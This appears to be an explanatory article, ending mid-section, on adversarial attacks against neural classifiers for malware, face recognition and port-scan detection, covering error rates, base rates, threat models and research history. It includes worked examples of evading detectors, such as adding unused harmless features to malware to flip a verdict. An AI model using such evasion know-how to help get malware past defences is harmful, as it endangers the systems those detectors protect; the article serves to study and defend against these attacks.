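# Security risks of neural classifiers in malware analysis, biometric identification and port-scan detection

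## What the three kinds of classifier do and what it means to fool one

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A neural network classifier is made of layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and its weights are learned from examples rather than set by rules written by a programmer. Researchers have proposed neural networks for three security tasks: deciding whether a file is malicious, identifying whose face or voice a sensor has captured, and deciding whether network traffic is a port scan. Companies already use some of these networks. In each task, someone gains when the classifier is wrong, and that person usually has some control over the input. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people manipulate inputs to cause such errors.

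### A file, a face and a series of connections

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, scans files automatically as they open and close, except for archives such as Zip files, according to text/plain's *Understanding Defender AV Scans* (2026), a post by a Microsoft employee who works on the product. Microsoft's documentation says that lightweight models on the computer classify each file within milliseconds. If a suspicious file needs more analysis, Defender stops it from running and submits it to a cloud service, where deep neural networks analyse its full contents and within seconds return a decision to allow or block it. Defender also uses hand-written rules, reputation data and other kinds of model, so a file that fools one of the networks may still be blocked.

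Face recognition systems perform two different tasks, verification and identification. In verification, a person claims an identity and the system checks it. For example, someone photographs an ID card with a phone and takes a selfie, and the software decides whether both show the same person. In identification, the person makes no claim, and the system searches a database for whoever is in front of the camera. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a slide set by Grother, Ngan and Watson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives paperless boarding of flights leaving the United States as an example of identification in use.

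Identification is the harder task because every stored face is another chance of a wrong match. At a threshold that accepts one pair of strangers in a million, a single search through 12 million faces would return twelve strangers on average, so large searches need a stricter threshold. Relatives are more likely than strangers to be wrongly matched. When NIST searched a gallery of that size with a photo of a presenter's sister, ten algorithms ranked the presenter first, though with weak scores.

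A program that offers a service, such as a web server, listens at a numbered port. A machine can have up to 65,535 such services, according to MITRE's *CAPEC-300*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns. Any service can run on any port, so an attacker who wants to know what a machine runs scans it by trying many ports and noting which ones answer. According to MITRE's *Remote System Discovery* (2026), the group behind the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland, which used malware that destroys data, surveyed its victims' systems with an off-the-shelf tool called Advanced Port Scanner.

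A scan is harder to identify than a malicious file because each connection in it may look ordinary. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the evidence in the relationship between many short connections from one source, which a detector misses if it examines connections one at a time. Administrators also scan their own networks for legitimate reasons, so MITRE's guidance for industrial networks advises against raising an alarm on scan volume alone.

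### From input to decision

A neural network works on numbers, so its input must first be turned into features, each a measured property. For files, Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) lists features including the size, the number of sections and the entropy (roughly, how random the bytes look). For network traffic, *DeepChronos* (2026), a research system for detecting multi-step attacks, summarises the preceding 60 seconds as the number of connections a source started, the number of distinct addresses and ports it contacted, and the proportion of connections that failed. It then scales each number to between 0 and 1. Face networks usually start from the pixels themselves.

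The building block of the network is the neuron. Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, writes it as

f(x) = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and the maximum replaces any negative result with zero. Take an invented port-scan detector with a single neuron and two scaled features: the number of distinct ports a source contacted, and the share of its connections that failed. Let the weights be 2 and 3 and the bias −3. A source with the values 0.8 and 0.9 scores 1.6 + 2.7 − 3 = 1.3. If the threshold is zero, the detector flags it.

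Real networks feed the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next and often have millions of weights. The last layer of a classification network typically gives a probability for each class. With enough neurons, such a network can approximate practically any function of its inputs.

Nobody sets those weights by hand. They begin as random guesses, as University of Virginia Research Computing's *Neural Networks* explains, and training improves them. The training program runs through examples with known answers and uses a loss function to measure how far the network's output lies from the right one. The average loss over all examples is the cost C, which depends on the full list of weights and biases, θ. The program then works out the slope of C with respect to every weight, the gradient ∇C, and takes a small step of size α downhill:

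θ(new) = θ(old) − α · ∇C(θ(old))

After many repetitions, the network fits the examples well, but it may not be the best possible network because the descent can end at a local minimum that is not the lowest. This basic procedure does not check the network's answers on inputs unlike the examples, and attackers will look for errors on those inputs.

Face recognition adds a step. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, and a second, usually simple program compares two embeddings and returns a similarity score. These scores are not probabilities, and their scale varies between algorithms. In an example from Grother and colleagues, two commercial algorithms compared photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One returned 7438.78 and the other 0.38308, and both scores counted as strong matches. The system's owner chooses the threshold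 for accepting a score as a match.

### Two kinds of error, and why rare attacks make one of them expensive

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious input that it passes as harmless. In biometrics, a false positive (or false match) means that the system matches samples from two different people, and a false negative (or false non-match) means that it fails to match two samples from the same person. Missed attacks can do severe damage, but according to the UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection*, frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a detector.

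Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so neither rate means much alone. Evaluators of face recognition therefore fix one and report the other. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one algorithm rejected about 1.1% of genuine pairs (a false non-match rate of 0.0108) at a threshold that accepted one in a million pairs of strangers (a false match rate of 0.000001). Judging an intrusion detector also requires both rates. According to *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a lower false-alarm rate may come with better detection or with more missed attacks.

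Even together, the detection rate and the false-positive rate can mislead if attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a network's 1,000,000 connections are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

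Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are real, so an analyst who investigates every alarm will usually find nothing. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless connections, a tenth of its current rate.

People tend to overlook how much the rarity of attacks matters, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about twenty of which belong to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson acknowledged that the starting figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they vary considerably,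 because harmless events so heavily outnumber intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000.

Accuracy, which Google's machine-learning course defines as the proportion of all classifications that are correct, does not show the problem. The detector in the table is 99% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

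### What counts as an adversarial example

All of these errors can happen by accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, while the input still does what the attacker needs. Write x for the original input and F(x) for the class that the classifier assigns to it. The attacker looks for

x* = x + d, with d as small as possible, such that F(x*) ≠ F(x)

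An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as another person's name, replaces the last condition with F(x*) = t. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) credit the term to Szegedy and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference taxonomy of attacks. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of d as ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

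The source flagged by the one-neuron detector had feature values of 0.8 and 0.9. The smallest change that brings its score down to the threshold is d = (−0.2, −0.3). Both values become 0.6, and the score becomes 1.2 + 1.8 − 3 = 0, which is no longer above the threshold. The second feature changes more because it has the larger weight. With a large network, the attacker needs an optimisation algorithm to find d, but still moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

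Distance is a sensible measure for images because pixel values vary almost continuously, and a person sees the same picture if every pixel changes only slightly. It is a poor measure for programs because one altered byte in the wrong place can stop a program from running, while a large block of data that the program never uses may leave its behaviour intact. An acceptable change to malware is therefore one that keeps the program working and malicious, however many bytes it touches. In a packet stream, an altered scan must still reach the ports and bring back answers. The scanner can alter its timing, its order or the traffic around it, but it cannot directly set the detector's failure feature to 0.6, because whether a connection succeeds depends on the machines at the other end.

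Researchers describe this gap as the difference between feature space, the lists of numbers that a classifier receives, and problem space, the real files, faces and packets behind them. A point in feature space may not correspond to any working program or possible traffic. Vassilev and colleagues report that two research groups working on network security got infeasible examples when they borrowed methods designed for continuous data such as images. Fooling a classifier with a list of features is therefore weaker evidence of a threat than fooling it with a real file or a real scan.

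### What the attacker wants, knows and can touch

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes during training by inserting or modifying training examples or by tampering with the model itself. An evasion attack comes after training and alters only the input. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker acts at both stages, planting a pattern in the training data and later adding it to an input to trigger the wrong answer.

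Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attacker goals: integrity violations, in which the model gives the answer the attacker wants; availability breakdowns, in which other users lose timely and reliable access to the service; and privacy compromises, which expose the training data or the model. Most attacks on the three kinds of classifier aim at integrity, but the desired error varies. Malware authors and people scanning ports want false negatives. A person in front of a camera may want a false match, to pass as someone else, or a false non-match, to go unrecognised. False positives can also be useful, since an attacker who can trigger false alarms at will can hide a real one among them. The base-rate arithmetic shows that even a small false-positive rate can produce enough false alarms to do this.

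The taxonomy also lists what an attacker may be able to control: the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code of the learning algorithm. The fifth item is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction that applies to attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose the labels. Evasion requires control of the input, which a malware author has almost by definition. A person facing an airport camera has much less control, because the camera, the lighting and the distance also affect the image.

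Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers, which may be full scores or only the final class. Gray-box attacks lie in between, and a common version in security research assumes that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses but not its weights. Few outsiders could have white-box knowledge of a commercial product, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. A high success rate in a white-box experiment shows that a weakness exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could find it.

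### Why accuracy on ordinary data is no guide

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly, usually measured on inputs from the same source as the training data. Accuracy under attack is the share that it labels correctly for every change d the attacker can make. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker can choose to leave the input unchanged, but it can be anywhere from that level down to zero. Testing on unaltered data can't determine how low it is.

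An attacker can get past an accurate detector just by trying many variants of a malicious file. If the detector catches 99% of malicious files, and each of 100 variants has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real variants resemble one another, so the true figure may be much lower. It may be higher if the attacker uses the detector's response to each variant to choose the next.

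A classifier can also be accurate because it relies on features that an attacker can easily change. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a linear support vector machine, which is not a neural network, to recognise Android malware. When the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app markets, it reached 99.4% accuracy and caught 96.4% of the malware. When both came from Google Play, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the share of malware caught fell to 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. The experiment involved no attack, but a malware developer could add that address to an app to make it look harmless.

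Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers assume an adaptive adversary, who studies the particular system and looks for its weaknesses, and that they test against white-box attacks where possible. They reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half failed, at least in part, to address attacks on the learning system itself.

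## Why neural networks were proposed for these tasks

Researchers proposed neural networks for security because the older methods required people to describe every threat in advance. Someone had to write the malware signature, set the limit above which traffic counted as a scan, or choose which measurements of a face to compare. These descriptions worked well on inputs that matched them but poorly on anything new.

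### What the older methods missed

A malware signature is a set of hand-written rules that identifies a small family of malicious files. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that such rules are usually too specific to catch new malware, even if it does the same things as the old. Malware authors exploit this weakness through polymorphism, in which they keep altering or disguising a program so that copies with the same behaviour look like different files. According to *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018), polymorphism is a main reason why Microsoft's protection software, then on more than 600 million computers, produced tens of millions of data points a day to analyse.

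Human analysts cannot keep up with the volume of new malware. The antivirus company McAfee counted 57.3 million new samples in the third quarter of 2017, or about 620,000 a day (cited in Singla and Bertino, 2019, *How Deep Learning Is Making Information Security More Intelligent*). Raff and colleagues note that an analyst may need more than ten hours to characterise a single program. At ten hours each, one day's samples would take over six million hours of work. Many samples are variants that don't need full study, but sorting them has to be automated.

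Defenders can also run a suspicious file in an isolated virtual machine and watch what it does. This takes a lot of computing power, and some malware detects the virtual machine and behaves harmlessly inside it.

Intrusion detection had similar trouble with rules. In 1998, most systems compared activity with rules that encoded a specialist's knowledge. Cannady's *Artificial Neural Networks for Misuse Detection* pointed out that a slight variation in an attack could keep it from matching any rule. An attack spread over a long period, or among several attackers, could also escape detection because each event looked harmless alone. Port-scan detectors often used fixed limits. The Network Security Monitor of 1990, for example, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 other addresses. Bhuyan, Bhattacharyya and Kalita's *Surveying Port Scans and Their Detection Methodologies* notes that a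 high limit causes fewer false alarms, but a careful scanner can stay below it.

Existing detectors missed some kinds of new attack more often than others. In 1998 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested the intrusion detectors it was funding on simulated traffic. *A Study in Using Neural Networks for Anomaly and Misuse Detection* (Ghosh and Schwartzbard, 1999) reports that the three best network-based systems caught roughly 20% of new denial-of-service attacks and less than 10% of new attempts to gain a local account from outside. But detectors caught new probes, the category closest to port scans, about as well as familiar ones. The need for a method that generalises was therefore less clear for port scans than for other attacks.

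Face recognition systems worked well under controlled conditions. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) noted that error rates on frontal photos had fallen by three orders of magnitude over twenty years. The systems did much worse when lighting, expression or age changed, or when something covered part of the face. Most used hand-designed features, and the leading systems combined tens of thousands of them.

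### The case for learning from examples

Neural networks were attractive mainly because a network trained on known attacks might generalise and recognise one that nobody had described. Cannady called this their most important advantage, and also expected them to cope with incomplete or distorted data and to work quickly enough to stop an attack before it did lasting damage.

Networks can also learn their own features. *Deep Learning in Information Security* (Thaler, Menkovski and Petkovic, 2018), a review of 77 papers, describes hand-designed features as laborious to make, often brittle and specific to one problem. Features for malware also need updating, because malware writers change their methods. Malicious files often break the rules of their format, which makes it hard to write a program that extracts features from them. A network that reads raw bytes or pixels avoids some of this work.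 Thaler and colleagues add that deep networks make good use of very large training sets and can handle inputs with a great many measurements, where older learning methods struggle.

Cannady foresaw two obstacles. Training might require thousands of attack sequences, which are sensitive and hard to obtain. Unlike the readable rules of an expert system, a network's weights also do not show why it gave an answer. When researchers simulate attacks because they lack real ones, an opaque network may learn some quirk of the simulation without anyone noticing.

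### Early intrusion detectors

*Intrusion Detection with Neural Networks*, by Ryan, Lin and Miikkulainen, presented the Neural Network Intrusion Detector (NNID) in 1997 to detect people using someone else's account. Its input was a day's record of how often a user ran each of 100 common Unix commands, and it had one output for each of the machine's ten users. NNID raised an alarm if no output exceeded 0.5 or if the strongest output corresponded to someone other than the account's owner.

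The researchers collected 89 daily records over 12 days, trained the network on eight randomly chosen days and tested it on the other four. They repeated this with four different splits. On average, the networks identified the right user 93% of the time, a false-alarm rate of 7%. All the false alarms concerned one person, who had used the machine on only three days.

NNID's 96% detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the test contained no intrusions. Ryan and colleagues generated 100 random command profiles, and the networks rejected only 63% of them as belonging to nobody and attributed the other 37% to one of the ten users. The researchers assumed that this user would be the account's owner one time in ten, so they counted 3.7% of the profiles as missed and the rest as detected. A real intruder whose commands resembled the owner's would be harder to catch than a random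 profile.

Cannady's prototype came closer to port-scan detection. A commercial monitor recorded about 10,000 network events, of which roughly 3,000 were simulated attacks, including port scans. Cannady prepared 9,462 of these records and set aside 1,000 at random for testing. The neural network had nine inputs, including the ports, addresses and packet data. On the test records, its outputs had a root mean square error of 0.070, and it identified the single simulated attack in each of three sample patterns.

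Root mean square error measures how far the outputs typically lie from their targets of 0 and 1, not the share of wrong answers. Singla and Bertino later reported an error rate of 0.06% for the prototype, apparently misreading its training error of 0.058.

The experiment did not test whether the network could detect attacks unlike those in its training data, as Cannady acknowledged. The network also processed one event at a time, although scans are mostly evident from the relationship between connections. Because its inputs included the source address, it may have learned to recognize the machines that ran the scanning tools rather than the scans themselves.

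Ghosh and Schwartzbard used the DARPA data to test whether neural networks could generalise. They monitored the events that programs generated on a Solaris computer rather than network traffic, and trained a separate neural network for each program to distinguish its normal behaviour from random sequences. A counter rose with each abnormal sequence and fell slowly over time, so only a burst of them set off an alarm.

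Ghosh and Schwartzbard's system caught 17 of 22 intrusive sessions (77.3%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 139 normal ones (2.2%). A second version, trained on attacks, caught 20 of the 22 but flagged 26 normal sessions (18.7%). They concluded that networks could generalise, but that false-positive rates would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 for the method to be useful. Their test was too small to confirm such an improvement, since one false alarm in 139 sessions is 0.7%.

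### Malware: from selected features to raw bytes

Singla and Bertino trace neural malware detection to a 1995 system by Kephart and colleagues. It searched boot sectors, the parts of a disk that start a computer, for three-byte strings that were common in infected sectors and rare in clean ones. The researchers had only 350 samples, and the 100 harmless ones were too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

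By 2013 the training sets were far larger. Dahl, Stokes and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Malware Classification Using Random Projections and Neural Networks*, used more than 2.6 million labelled samples. Their difficulty was the number of possible features, which can run to tens or hundreds of millions. Even after they had selected the most useful ones, too many remained for a neural network. They shortened the list with a random projection:

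z = Rx

Here x is the list of selected features, R is a fixed table of random numbers, and z is the much shorter list that the network receives. Each entry of z is a random weighted sum of the features in x. These sums roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so files that differed before the projection usually still differ afterwards. According to Singla and Bertino, the projection shortens the list by a factor of 45.

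A single network misclassified 0.49% of samples, and a group of networks misclassified 0.42%. Singla and Bertino give the false-positive rate as roughly 0.83%, or about 8,300 false alarms per million harmless files. People had also designed the feature types, such as sequences of operating system calls, and collecting these features required running each file.

MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs neither step. It reads the raw bytes of a Windows program, about two million of them, without running it. First it replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because the numerical value of a byte says little about its meaning. It then applies 128 filters, each of which looks for a learned pattern in successive blocks of 500 bytes. For each filter k, the network keeps only the strongest response in the whole file:

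h(k) = max over all blocks i of r(k, i)

where r(k, i) is the response of filter k to block i. The final layers combine the 128 maxima into a decision. Taking the maximum allows MalConv to find a revealing passage anywhere in the file, which is useful because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order. With an average, the rest of the file would drown out a feature that occurred only once.

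The researchers trained MalConv on files from an antivirus company. They tested it on other files from the same company and on a second set, which combined publicly available malware with harmless files from a clean Windows installation and common applications. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on malicious files and the accuracy on harmless ones. With 400,000 training files, MalConv scored 89.6% on the company's files and 88.1% on the second set. With about two million, which took a month on eight graphics processors, it scored 90.9% and 94.0%. An older method that looks for fixed byte sequences scored 91.6% and 82.6% after training on the same two million files, so MalConv's advantage was its higher accuracy on files from another source.

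Average error rates of 6% and 9% are too high for software that blocks files automatically. Raff and colleagues also considered a less demanding use, ranking files so that analysts examine the most suspicious first. MalConv did this well. Given one malicious and one harmless file, it scored the malicious one higher about 98% of the time. The researchers predicted that evading MalConv would take considerably more work than evading the byte-sequence method, which a change to a single byte can disrupt, but they did not report testing this with an attack.

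Other researchers have applied convolutional networks, the family to which MalConv belongs, to the raw bytes of PDF files. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) reports that more recent detectors use Transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Faces: from alignment to embeddings

DeepFace, a system from Facebook, still relied partly on hand-designed geometry. It located 67 points on a face, fitted them to a general 3D model of a head and warped the photo into a frontal view. A nine-layer network then worked directly from the pixels. Taigman and colleagues trained it on four million photos to identify which of more than 4,000 people each one showed. To compare new faces, they ignored the final classification layer and used the output of the layer before it as an embedding.

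DeepFace reached 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test in which a program decides whether two photos show the same person. Its error rate was more than 27% lower than that of the best previous system, and its accuracy was close to human performance.

A year later, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, presented a system from Google that dropped the 3D alignment and needed only a close crop of the face. They also trained the embedding directly, with groups of three photos: a first photo a, another photo p of the same person, and a photo n of someone else. If f(x) is the embedding of photo x, training aims for

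‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

The squared distance between two photos of one person should be at least 0.2 smaller than the squared distance to a photo of a stranger. The loss for each group of three photos is the shortfall from this target, or zero if the target is met. Suppose the squared distances are 0.9 to the same person and 1.0 to the stranger. The network already ranks the two correctly, but the loss is 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training continues to move the stranger's photo farther away.

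Most random groups of photos already meet the training target, so the network learns nothing from them, while the hardest groups can make it give every face the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues therefore favoured photos of other people whose embeddings were farther away than the matching photo's but still inside the margin.

FaceNet was trained on between 100 and 200 million photos of about eight million people. It represents each face as an embedding of 128 numbers. Its accuracy on the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) benchmark was 99.63%, and its error rate of 0.37% was 30% lower than that of the best published result. On a similar test with YouTube videos, its accuracy was 95.12%.

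LFW is an easier test than many real uses. Taigman and colleagues point out that about three quarters of its faces are male and that most belong to celebrities photographed by professionals. LFW accuracy also does not show how a system performs at a strict threshold. If a system wrongly accepted 0.37% of strangers, one search of a gallery of 12 million faces would return about 44,000 false matches. The algorithm in the Biometric Update report was tested at a much stricter threshold of one false match per million pairs of strangers.

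### Port scans: high scores from few datasets

Neural networks have also scored well at detecting port scans. Bhuyan and colleagues list a detector of slow or small probes with a reported detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In *Combating TCP Port Scan Attacks Using Sequential Neural Networks*, Hartpence and Kwasinski (2020) used several networks to sort packets into increasingly specific types, then ran a further analysis to detect scans. They reported recognition rates above 99% for the packets and similar success on recordings of real scans.

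*Machine Learning and Port Scans* (Pittman, 2023) gathers 34 results from 15 studies, with scores from 37.92% to 100%. Nearly half of the results (16) come from one public dataset, CICIDS2017.

| Method | Results | Scores on all datasets | Scores on CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 9 | 63.52–100% | 63.52–99.94% |
| Random forests | 8 | 78.09–100% | 84.14–99.98% |
| Support vector machines | 4 | 89.61–99.87% | 89.61–99.87% |
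| Regression | 5 | 59.21–94.00% | 59.21–94.00% |
| Naive Bayes | 8 | 37.92–99.70% | 37.92–93.02% |

Pittman ranked simple neural networks first and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, second. The results on CICIDS2017 do not support that ranking. Four of the five random forests scored above 99.7%, but only one of the four neural networks did. In one of the studies, a random forest scored 99.93%, a simple neural network 99.11% and a convolutional network 63.52% on the same dataset. The evidence that neural networks outperform simpler methods at detecting port scans is therefore weak.

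The choice of data can matter as much as the method. Seven of the 13 scores of 99% or more come from the CICIDS2017 dataset. In a study by Bertoli and colleagues, regression scored 92% on one dataset and 70% on another, while naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, scored 78% and 55%. Even on CICIDS2017 alone, naive Bayes scored 93.02% in one study and 37.92% in another, so how researchers prepare the data or set up the test may also have a large effect.

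Few of the studies report which kinds of scan they tested. This matters because one that did, also using naive Bayes, scored 98% on aggressive scans but 82% on stealthy ones. Pittman's tables also label the scores "Accuracy (F1)", although accuracy and F1 are different measures. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks that the detector catches. Pittman set out to collect false-positive rates too, but the tables contain none, so nobody can calculate how many false alarms these detectors would raise on a network where scans are rare.

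### How test data can flatter a classifier

A classifier may score highly because it has learned something about how researchers assembled the dataset. Many malware studies took their harmless files from a clean Windows installation and their malicious ones from a public collection. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such data learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", and did not generalise to files from an antivirus company, although models trained on the company's files did generalise to the public ones. Arp and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in their Android classifier.

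Splitting the data at random can also inflate a score. A detector in use classifies only files and traffic that are newer than its training data, and both change as developers update their software and attackers adapt. With a random split, some training examples are newer than the test examples, so the classifier has already seen some of those changes. Ryan and colleagues chose their training days at random, and Cannady chose his test records at random. Neither experiment shows how much this raised the score. The effect was probably small over NNID's 12 days, but it could be larger in a malware collection that spans years.

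A method's success in one field also does not reliably predict its success in another. Thaler and colleagues argue that a method which works on one type of data will most likely work on similar data in another field, but executable files turned out to be unlike the images and sound for which researchers had developed many of their techniques. The same byte value can be part of a text, an instruction or an icon, depending on where it occurs. When Raff and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales values inside a network during training, MalConv failed to learn. The best models with batch normalisation reached 60% accuracy on the training data and 50% on the test data, no better than guessing. Malware also differs from most photographs in that its authors deliberately change it to avoid recognition.

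Some neural networks for malware detection have nevertheless been deployed. Singla and Bertino report that the security company Invincea put one on its cloud analysis platform, and that it detected 95% of malware with a false-positive rate of 0.1% in tests on more than 400,000 files. The base-rate problem affects the deep networks in Microsoft Defender less because they receive mostly suspicious files. A higher proportion of these are malware, so the networks raise fewer false alarms for each correct detection.

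## How an input that fools a neural network is computed

An attacker who wants a classifier to pass a malicious file has to decide what to change in it. If the classifier is linear, the choice takes only arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score s, which the logistic function can turn into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a malware detector gives a file a score of 2.0, which means an 88% probability of malware, and flags any file above 50%. The attacker knows the weights and finds three harmless features the file lacks, such as permissions it could request but never use. These features have weights of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7.

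| Feature added | Score | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 88% |
| Weight −0.9 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Weight −0.8 | 0.3 | 57% |
| Weight −0.7 | −0.4 | 40% |

The third addition flips the verdict, and the program still does everything it did before.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each number in its input, because the effect of one number depends on the others. But anyone who has the network can compute its gradient at a particular input, which is a list of slopes showing how fast the score changes as each number changes. Close to that input, the slopes work like the weights in the table.

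### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Suppose the attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε. The score moves furthest if every change has the full size ε and the sign that suits its weight. If the average absolute weight is m, the total shift is

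shift = ε · m · n

With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and changes of 0.1, each input contributes 0.001 and the total shift is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0. If the signs of the changes were random, most contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.03, so a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

Many parts of a neural network are nearly linear, although the network as a whole is not. A neuron that computes max(0, …), for example, is linear wherever its output is positive. Designers favour such parts because they make training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that a single change to the input, computed as if the network were linear, would often fool it, and their experiments confirmed this.

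Goodfellow and colleagues' argument replaced an earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that highly non-linear networks might contain countless tiny pockets of error, scattered among the correct answers like rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, even though separate networks were unlikely to have the same pockets. They also found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers when they added more and more of the same change to an image.

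### What else might explain adversarial examples

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out a gap in the linear argument. As the number of inputs grows, the ordinary score grows too, so the shift need not become larger relative to it. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took an equally visible change, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

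They also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, so changing its answer required repainting the right half, which anyone would notice. Linearity and many inputs are therefore not enough to make a classifier easy to fool.

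Tanay and Griffin proposed that networks can be fooled because of where the boundary between classes lies. Real images fill only a thin slice of all possible pixel combinations. A boundary can separate the classes well within that slice but tilt so that it passes very close to the images in other directions. Ordinary test images hardly vary in those directions, so testing on them never detects the tilt.

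Later results on linearity are mixed. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that two-layer networks with random weights are nearly linear over large regions, and that one step along the gradient is very likely to change the network's answer. For an input with d numbers, the step is about 1/√d of the input's Euclidean length, or roughly 1% for 10,000 numbers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the proof to networks with more layers. It also notes that high-dimensional geometry explains why adversarial examples are common, but not why they are easy to find.

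These proofs cover untrained networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions, which conflicts with the linear account.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation, based on the training data, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that networks learn patterns that do predict the class but that a small change to the input can reverse. If f(x) measures how strongly a pattern is present and the label y is +1 or −1, the pattern is useful when the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive, and robust when that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Useful patterns that are not robust are called "non-robust features".

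To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues randomly chose a wrong class for each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They altered each image slightly until a network assigned it to the wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, almost every image in the new training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. When they instead used a fixed rule to pick the wrong class from the true one, which made the visible content systematically misleading, the network still classified 43.7% correctly. The small alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

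Arp and colleagues' Android classifier was not a neural network, but it used a similar pattern, the web address that it associated with harmless apps.

Some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data, while others exploit bugs in a single network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared the attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They classified an altered image as exploiting patterns in the data if it also changed the other networks' answers, and as a bug of the attacked network if it did not. Bugs were common when the permitted change was very small, while larger changes mostly exploited shared patterns. Bugs were also fragile. Small random rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the correct label for about 86% of the images designed to fool only one network, whereas 95% of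 ordinary adversarial images still fooled the network after these changes.

The newest proposals look inside the network. A layer can represent more patterns than it has neurons if the patterns' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If pattern i has strength a(i) and direction v(i), the layer's reading of pattern j is

a(j) + sum over all other i of a(i) · (v(i) · v(j))

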